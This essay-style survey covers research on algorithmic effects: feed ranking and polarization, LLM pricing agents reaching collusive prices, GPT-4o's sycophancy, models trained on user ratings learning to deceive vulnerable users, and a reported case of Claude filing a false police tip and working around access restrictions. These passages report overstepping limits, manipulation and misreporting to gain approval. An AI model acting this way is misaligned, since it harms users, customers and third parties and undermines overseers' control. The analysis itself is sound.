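In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts have effects that last for days. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A browser extension intercepted the ranked feeds of 1,256 X users in summer 2024, and a large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. For a week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

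Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. According to the preprint, each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Seeing hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder at the time, but these emotions had faded by the final survey. The experiment detected no change in how often people liked or reposted, although a larger study might detect one.

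The test changed only one part of the feed, so it identifies a cause more precisely than switching a whole algorithm on or off. But it used the researchers' own ranking, so although it shows that the position of hostile posts affects how people feel about their opponents, it doesn't show how much X's ranker contributes. The preprint's evidence on this is mixed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a ranker that maximises engagement will tend to promote politics, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

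Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension for six months rather than a week, around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

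This effect is too small to make ranking a main cause of political hostility. It may understate what a platform could achieve, though, because the extension worked only on computers and participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a firm cannot assume that any less hostile feed would lose users.

### Viewers' choices on YouTube

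In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) provide some of the strongest evidence that viewers' own preferences matter more than YouTube's recommendations in determining whether they watch extreme videos. Journalists and researchers used to worry that the recommendations led people step by step towards such videos. The team took 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of a large panel of American households and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos.

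For each real person's viewing history, four bots with YouTube accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that the recommender had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three watched only videos that YouTube recommended. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random one from the sidebar, and the third took a random one from the homepage. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

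In another experiment, bots with a history of watching far-right videos switched to the viewing habits of a moderate person. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage much longer. A recommender that drew people towards extremes regardless of what they watched would not have adjusted so quickly.

This attribution test keeps the program and the viewing history the same and varies who chooses the next video. The result is strong evidence against the claim that the recommender radicalises people on its own. However, the real person may have found some of her videos through YouTube's suggestions, so the test compares relying entirely on the recommender with using it as she actually did. It does not show what she would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

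The result also applies only to recent years. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that the change cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say the change may explain part of the difference between their findings and earlier accusations, but that they cannot test this without recreating the old system. If it does, the recommender's moderating influence is partly due to the staff who changed it.

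### A simulated network

People might also sort themselves into hostile camps without any ranking, simply by choosing whom to follow. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built an artificial platform to test this. Its 500 users were language models, each playing a character with the age, politics and interests of a respondent to an American election survey. At each step, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

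About 92% of the simulated users' follows went to people from their own party. This corresponds to the network's average of −0.84 on a scale from −1 (all follows within one's own party) to +1 (all follows outside it). A tenth of the users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and more partisan users attracted slightly more attention. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms and may be rooted in how networks grow.

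Their basic platform did have a simple ranking algorithm, though. Half of each timeline was posts from strangers, and the program favoured those with many reposts. A variant that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a fairer test of their conclusion. Users still followed their own side just as strongly, so the partisan clustering did not depend on ranking. But inequality fell, with the most popular user averaging 56 followers instead of 203, because popular posts no longer gained extra visibility. The link between partisanship and attention became stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more among ordinary ones.

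The simulation is useful for attribution because it can run the same characters through both versions of the platform, which is impossible with real people. But the characters are language models, which may portray Republicans and Democrats as caricatures. Two other models produced the same basic result, but they could share the same stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg therefore treat their findings as a starting point. If real networks work similarly, a platform that abandoned ranking would spread attention more evenly among its users, who would keep following people they agree with.

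## Evidence from pricing and advertising

Attribution tests are harder to run on prices than on feeds because changing one shop's pricing program also changes the data its rivals' programs learn from. Economists have therefore tested these programs in simulated markets, where they often reach high prices that nobody told them to charge. Whether this is collusion depends on what keeps the prices high.

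### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two online shops pay £10 for each kettle and compete for 100 possible customers a week. The table uses the demand formula that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used to test pricing programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), with prices converted to pounds.

| Prices | Weekly profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge £14.73 | £223 each |
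| Both charge £19.25 | £338 each |
| One charges £16.60, the other £19.25 | £412 and £200 |

When both shops charge £14.73, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single week). A monopolist who owned both shops would charge £19.25.

If both shops charge £19.25, either can raise its profit for a week from £338 to £412 by cutting its price to £16.60. But if the other shop responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the first shop earns £223 in every later week, £115 less than before the cut. Let δ be the value today of a pound that arrives next week. The cut is unprofitable if δ is at least (412 − 338) / (412 − 223), or about 0.39. Each shop only needs to see the other's prices and expect retaliation, so they can keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

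Prices can also be high by mistake. A program that ignores its rivals may underestimate how many customers a lower price would attract, and so reduce its own profit by charging too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore reserve the word "collusion" for cases in which rewards and punishments give each firm a reason to keep its price up. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broader definition, covering any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design.

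### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores. Each score estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging a certain price after the two shops charged certain prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 pairs of previous prices, and so 3,375 scores. After each period the program updates the score it has just used:

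new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score for the new pair of prices)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. In the main example, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old score is 6, the profit is 0.3 and the best score for the new pair is 6.2, the new score is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time.

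The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could communicate only through their prices. The researchers measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). This *profit gain* was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. It was 85% in the main example, which would give each kettle shop about £320 a week. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

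To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Where both had settled on the equivalent of £17.80, the other program responded with a cut of about 13%. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more from the cut than it gained.

Programs with no memory cannot retaliate, and programs that maximize only immediate profit do not take future retaliation into account. Both kinds learned to price almost competitively, which is good evidence that the high prices did not come from a general failure to learn.

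The programs learned slowly, however. In one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Their learning was also specific to the rival they had trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

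### Language models that set prices

Large language models don't need this long training, which makes them more plausible as pricing tools. Fish and colleagues (latest version August 2026) put two agents running on GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent received its costs, an upper limit on what customers would pay, up to 100 periods of sales and prices, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars. They also did not identify the competitor as a program.

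The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. The first added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level. The second version's average price was equivalent to £16.89 for a £10 kettle. The first version led to substantially higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

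The second version changed the emphasis but gave the agents no new knowledge. When asked whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, agents with either version answered yes 20 times out of 20. A shopkeeper could easily choose between the two wordings without suspecting that the choice mattered.

One reason for the high prices may be that the agents' written plans favored avoiding price wars. Of the 239 sentences in the plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 39p on the kettle scale, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 38p.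 Both tests also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, but the erasure cannot explain both results because the prices moved in opposite directions.

An instruction to value early profits more than later ones made almost no difference to the average price, which was £16.85. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than before. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made it more prominent.

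The effect persists in newer models. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged £17.90, more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In follow-up work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

Agents can also avoid competition by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents decide how much of two goods to produce. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one good, and the benefit to consumers fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Some specialisation was efficient because each firm could make its own good more cheaply, but a similar division appeared when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Many of the six models divided the markets, but only a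 few restricted production enough to harm consumers.

### How fragile the high prices are

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself, whereas real competitors may use different software, data and instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these factors one at a time. The table shows how far prices ended up above or below the competitive level.

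| Agents in the market | DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two that maximise long-run profit | +22% | +57% |
| One that maximises long-run profit, one immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| Two that maximise long-run profit, but only one sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Two that maximise immediate profit | about 0% | −29% |

With the DeepSeek model, prices also fell as the number of sellers rose. Three agents reached prices 36% above the competitive level, but four reached only 11% and five only 3%. An agent facing a Q-learning program never settled at a stable high price, but when a larger and a smaller DeepSeek model were paired, prices ended up 21% above the competitive level. The larger model held a fairly steady price, and the smaller one came to follow it.

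The word "fragile" fits the DeepSeek results better than the GPT-5-mini results. Pairing different GPT-5-mini agents lowered their prices, but these pairs still charged more, relative to the competitive level, than pairs of identical DeepSeek agents.

How a shop connects a model to its market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied shops that sell identical goods, so the cheaper shop gets every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. Most standard learning programs end up near that price. Language-model agents that set a price every period, using the full record of both shops' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that received only a summary of their own results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An inspector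 who looks only at the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines whether prices stay high.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison of the two instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first instruction again produced higher prices, but the second usually produced prices below the competitive level. Garra then tried three remedies with the first instruction, running each seven times. The figures below give the average price on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level).

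| Remedy | Average price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| A hidden penalty for persistent overcharging | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

The agents facing the penalty had no information about the rule behind it except their lower profits. The last figure uses new benchmarks because a third seller lowers the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues got a larger effect from an instruction alone. When they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, most pairs cut their prices nearly to cost. Customers would benefit, but a shop has little incentive to write an instruction that eliminates its profit.

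For the attribution test, these experiments show that prices depend on the deployer's instructions, the model, and the rival's software, which the deployer does not control.

### Petrol stations and other real firms

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

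According to an earlier working paper by Assad, adopting pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the results point to weaker competition. They do not show how it weakened, because the study used data on prices and not on the programs. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, write that adoption "may have softened competition".

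Evidence from other industries is less specific. Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Firms that adopted AI pricing went on to have faster markup growth. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that is better at finding customers who will pay more.

### Colluding or merely settling

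Calvano and colleagues' programs collude even by the strict definition. When one program undercut the other, prices fell enough to make undercutting unprofitable, and when retaliation was impossible, prices stayed near the competitive level. The programs also come closer to authoring their effect, in the thin sense, than a feed ranker that happens to shift its readers' politics, because high prices bring in the profit that training rewards and the programs' responses to price cuts help to sustain those prices. Since the strategies work only for a particular pair, it is more accurate to attribute the result to the pair than to either program.

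The evidence is weaker for language models. Fish and colleagues looked at how agents responded to ordinary price changes rather than forcing a price cut. When a rival cut its price by £1, agents cut theirs by an average of about 10p under the first version of the instructions and 2p under the second. This is consistent with mild punishment, and the agents that responded more strongly also charged higher prices. Garra found the opposite pattern, with cuts of 8p and 17p respectively. If fear of punishment were the main thing keeping prices up, one would expect the agents that retaliated more to charge more.

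Some language models may simply reach an acceptable price and stop changing it. They also do not always pursue profit well. The GPT-5-mini agents meant to maximise immediate profit charged so little that they earned almost nothing. Bichler and colleagues, who avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, also found markets where prices never settle. One agent keeps its price high while the other repeatedly undercuts it, and both prices stay above cost. Customers pay too much whatever keeps prices high, but the remedy may depend on the cause. For example, hiding rivals' prices makes retaliation difficult, but it may do little about a program that overcharges because its estimate of demand is wrong.

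### When the shop knows

Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it will lead her to collude. The chatbot assures her that it won't, as GPT-4 did when the researchers asked, and she lets it set her prices. If several merchants do this and prices rise, none of them will have intended the increase.

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop notices after six months that her margin has doubled. She cannot tell why from the margin alone, since customers may just like her kettles. But if the program repeatedly wrote in its plans that it should avoid undercutting the rival, she has a good idea of the reason. Facebook could say that it wanted engagement and merely tolerated the anger that came with it. The shop owner cannot as easily say that she wants the profit and merely tolerates the high price, because her extra profit is the extra money her customers pay. If she keeps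 the program for the sake of that profit, she intends the high price.

A seller who keeps a price that her algorithm raised need not intend to form a cartel. A shopkeeper who sets prices by hand can also keep them high because she expects her rival to do the same, and Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements. The US Justice Department has rejected the excuse that "the model did it", which may explain how the seller's price first rose but not why she left it there.

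### Who sees an advertisement

Advertising platforms can also unintentionally show an advert mostly to men or mostly to white people when the advertiser asked to reach everyone. Suppose an employer offers £1 per click for a job advert aimed at all adults in a city. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click, so it values each showing at 2p for a man and 1p for a woman. If another advertiser offers 1.5p for every showing, this small difference in predicted clicks leads the platform to show the job advert to every man and no woman.

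Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) that Facebook's system skewed the delivery of job adverts by gender and race. They bought adverts for various jobs and gave them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Facebook did not report users' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which a user's region indicated their race.

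The researchers tested whether the skew came from users, which could have happened if men had clicked on some adverts more than women and the system had then adapted. They made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a blank space but software could still detect the image. Delivery was skewed much as it was with visible pictures. Since users could not see the pictures, Facebook's system must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested. Those predictions presumably drew on how people had responded to earlier adverts. The advertiser's choice of picture and budget also affected who saw the advert, though the advertiser may not have known this.

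In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann ruled out another explanation, that the system was only matching people to jobs they were qualified for. They compared adverts for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers were more often women. The jobs required similar qualifications, yet Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men. The researchers did not find this skew on LinkedIn, so automated advert delivery does not inevitably produce it.

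Under a 2022 settlement with the US government, Facebook's owner, Meta, built a program that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen a housing advert with those of the eligible audience, and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer together. Meta began using it in 2023 and extended it to adverts for jobs and credit. When Imana, Korolova and two colleagues tested the program in 2025, they found that it reduced the differences between groups, but that advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so the same budget showed an opportunity to fewer people. The researchers also tried their own simpler method, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

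## Evidence from chatbots and agents acting for users

Feed rankers and pricing programs influence people by choosing which posts to show or what prices to set. A chatbot influences them through what it writes, and an LLM agent can also fill in forms, run commands and send messages to strangers. Much of the evidence about what goes wrong with chatbots and agents comes from the companies that make them.

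### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account from early May, adds that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*.

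To refine a model, OpenAI gives it a prompt, rates its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts it to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior, much as the weights on likes and comments shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

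An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks about her plan to put all her savings into a café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Suppose the weight starts at 30% and two teams each propose a change that raises it by ten percentage points. Each team tests its own change alone and finds that training still favours the candid answer, but with both changes in place, training favours flattery.

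Before its release, the combined model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they were poorly suited to detecting that the model had learned to get those ratings. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

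OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old model was a rough test of whether the update had caused the flattery, because the users stayed the same and only the model changed. The result leaves little doubt that it had, but can't show which part of the update was responsible. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, noticed that OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as an additional reward for the first time, and he considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. He may be right that the ratings were the main cause. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

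Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a sycophantic model, and the company's published guidelines explicitly discouraged one. But staff had discussed the risk for some time, so the effect was foreseeable, though unintended. The racial disparity in the health-care score was a by-product of predicting costs, whereas flattery helped the model meet its objective, because flattering answers won approval and training rewarded approval. This is some reason to call the model and its training process together the author of the effect in the thin sense.

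### What models learn from users' ratings

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated the mechanism about five months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. The conversations involved emotional support, advice about risky choices, bookings and political questions. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation or deception. For example, a model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because they would rate the conversation before finding out.

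The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to such tactics. The model learned to identify those users from cues in the conversation and still treated everyone else well. In one exchange, a trained model urged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his work week.

This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a model by its average behaviour. About 20 in 1,000 test conversations would involve a susceptible user, so a model could mistreat all of these users and still behave well 98% of the time. Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter harmful answers out of the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

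The researchers had decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers, so the experiments don't show how many real people would. OpenAI also combined user ratings with other signals, and it reported a general change in GPT-4o's manner, not one aimed at vulnerable people. The experiments do show that training a model on approval can make it deceptive without anyone asking for that, and that the satisfaction of most users is weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

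### Do people talk like chatbots?

Chatbots may also be changing how people write and speak, which no developer seems to have intended. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" unusually often. Users' or raters' approval may partly explain this too. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward imitated the rating stage of training and found that people tended to prefer versions of a text that contained such words.

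The change is visible in scientific writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024, comparing each word's actual use with a projection of its earlier trend. "Delves" appeared in 2024 more than 25 times as often as expected. From the whole set of excess words, the researchers estimated that at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts had been processed with a language model. But this mostly measures how many scientists use the software, since someone who lets a chatbot polish her abstract may never say "delve" herself.

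Speech is therefore better evidence. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), had ChatGPT edit human texts to identify the words it tends to add. They then looked for these words in about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some of them up to 51% more than in the previous three years. A 51% rise is noticeable but modest, since a word that used to come up in two talks out of a hundred would now come up in three. A later version of the study added some 770,000 podcast episodes and compared each word with a weighted mix of synonyms that ChatGPT does not favour. It still found an abrupt rise in the use of ChatGPT's words after the release.

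The rise has several other possible explanations. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot had written or edited, in which case their own vocabulary need not have changed. To try to exclude this, Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek analysed 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025). They found a moderate increase in words associated with chatbots and no consistent change in the synonyms of those words. The words may also have been coming into fashion anyway, and ChatGPT may have picked up the trend from its training data. The comparison with synonyms doesn't rule this out, since fashion alone can favour "delve" over "explore". Anderson and colleagues leave the question open. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so there is no obvious group of unexposed speakers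 to serve as a control.

Chatbots probably had some influence, given the timing and the number of words involved, though part of it may be indirect, through reading chatbot-edited text or talking to colleagues who use chatbots. People can also resist this influence. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" became less common in preprint abstracts soon after observers pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT, while "significant", which attracts less notice, kept becoming more common.

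Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that people's use of a chatbot's words is not evidence that they also adopt its decisions. They are more concerned about a feedback loop in which chatbots influence how people write, and later models train on that writing. Developers can filter machine-written text out of their training data, but they can't filter out this influence. If speakers have picked up "meticulous" from a chatbot, the next model will learn it from human speech. This would be a social effect in Airoldi's sense, but it still looks like a by-product, because training rewarded the model for producing text that raters liked, whether or not anyone repeated its words.

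### Claude on other people's websites

In July 2026 Anthropic was testing whether its model Claude Haiku 4.5 could make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model as writing on the form, "I may have information regarding this case." The model then submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real killing. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification about the tip went to a spam folder and that Anthropic came across the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

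Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, lists the tip as one of several kinds of unintended action. Claude had also run commands on an outside server, accessed data that was restricted or required a fee, and exceeded the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The tip's minimal impact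 was partly luck, since an investigator could have read it and spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) describes how most of the cases came to light. In July, Anthropic started to review transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the model should have had no internet access. It later widened the search to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude access to grade it on realistic tasks. It then cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that a new monitoring tool reliably catches such actions. It also began to change Claude's training, notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House. The Trump administration still responded to the disclosures with a warning that AI companies should secure their systems, according to The Business Times'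 *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip does not fit this description well. The model left it when it had to find something to do on a page that asks for tips, and as far as the published accounts show, nothing was blocking it.

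As Rijo notes, Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or how often the actions occurred. Outsiders know that Claude can do these things, but not whether it does them in one run in a hundred or one in a million.

### Whether an LLM agent has a better claim than a ranker

The word "acts" fits an LLM agent that files a police tip more easily than it fits a feed ranker. Whatever a ranker learns, it only outputs an order of posts, because the firm built it to do that. Anthropic's testers gave Claude a browser and a general instruction. They did not decide that it would contact the police or what it would claim to have seen, and no one approved the form before Claude sent it.

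LLM agents also show a kind of independence that rankers can't, because they can act against instructions given in words. A platform controls its ranker through weights and training data, so the ranker may produce results that the staff dislike, but it has no verbal instruction to disobey. Claude's testers had told it not to submit anything destructive, and it submitted a false statement about a murder. It is less clear how much independence this shows, because the testers had also asked Claude to invent its own tasks. The workarounds are better evidence, because Claude took steps that nobody had requested to finish a task despite a restriction. People still set those tasks, as they do in tests of how long a model can work unaided.

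Attributing the effects to the system is harder. Anthropic can use its logs to tie an act to one model and one set of instructions, which is impossible when millions of feeds gradually change what people believe. But the logs don't show why the model sent the tip. Finding the cause would require giving the same pages and instructions to other models, and different instructions to the same model, many times over. If only Haiku 4.5 filed tips, its training would be the likely cause. If most models did, the design of the original test would matter more. Anthropic has published no such comparison, whereas the experiment on X randomly assigned thousands of people to a feed, so the evidence for attribution is, for now, stronger for the ranker.

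Cutting off internet access doesn't settle the question either. It will prevent further false tips, but that doesn't prove that access caused the earlier ones. Locking an employee out of the office also prevents her from misbehaving there, whatever the cause of her misbehavior.

It also matters whether the unwanted steps served a goal. A post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* distinguishes failing systems that systematically pursue unintended goals from those that are a "hot mess" and take nonsensical actions that further no goal. Changing the obstacle could help tell these apart. If Claude stops looking for a workaround once the direct route is open, and looks for a different one when the restriction changes, the workaround is a means to finishing the task. If it takes odd steps regardless, it is unreliable. The label "persistence" implies that the steps served a goal, but without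 rates of such steps in runs with and without a restriction, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgment.

### Defects described as conduct

These episodes can all be described without treating the models as agents. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the GPT-4o episode "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's explanation to a good account of a service outage. On this reading, "flattered", "persisted" and "misbehaved" are colourful names for product faults. The companies responded as makers of faulty goods do, by withdrawing a version, repairing it and improving their tests. Such words are also open to Rehak's objection that they divert attention from the organisations involved, which here rewarded one model for gaining approval and directed another to random live websites.

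OpenAI's own account supports this reading. It explains the flattery through reward signals, their weights and a missing test, without needing to assume that GPT-4o wanted to please anyone. The flattery can still be a defect even though the model did what its training rewarded, because the fault can lie in the design. A car that tips over in sharp bends because its designers made it too tall is defective even if every part works.

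Describing a system's conduct can help people predict it. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from bugs, and the distinction affects what an engineer should expect after a repair. An engineer who sees Claude's workarounds as separate faults will fix each one and consider the job finished, while one who thinks Claude tends to get around whatever stops it from completing a task will expect it to try another route when the first is blocked. The second engineer is taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, and can still call the tendency a defect and expect the manufacturer to remove it.

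Anthropic's new monitoring tool offers a partial test of the two descriptions. According to Rijo, it blocked every case in the company's report. If Claude stops when it is blocked, a list of faults is an adequate description. If it finds another way that nobody thought to list, engineers will do better to think about what it is trying to accomplish.

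## Who is responsible for unintended effects

When a faulty product injures someone, people usually blame the manufacturer that built it badly or the operator who misused it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this practice fails for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what such a machine will do later. It would therefore be wrong to hold them responsible for it. In his view, society must either stop using learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap* that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

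*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel somebody should bear and how much the leading theories allow them to assign. If a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, even if the owner wants someone to blame, because nobody ought to bear responsibility. Da Silva also reports a stricter definition by Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists only when a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would be. A gap in this sense requires something like thin agency. Anyone who regards the feed ranker as a mere tool should therefore expect no gap, because responsibility for what a tool does stays with its makers and users.

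Matthias's argument has three premises, the last of which he could leave unstated in 2004:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they can control and foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee its later behaviour.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

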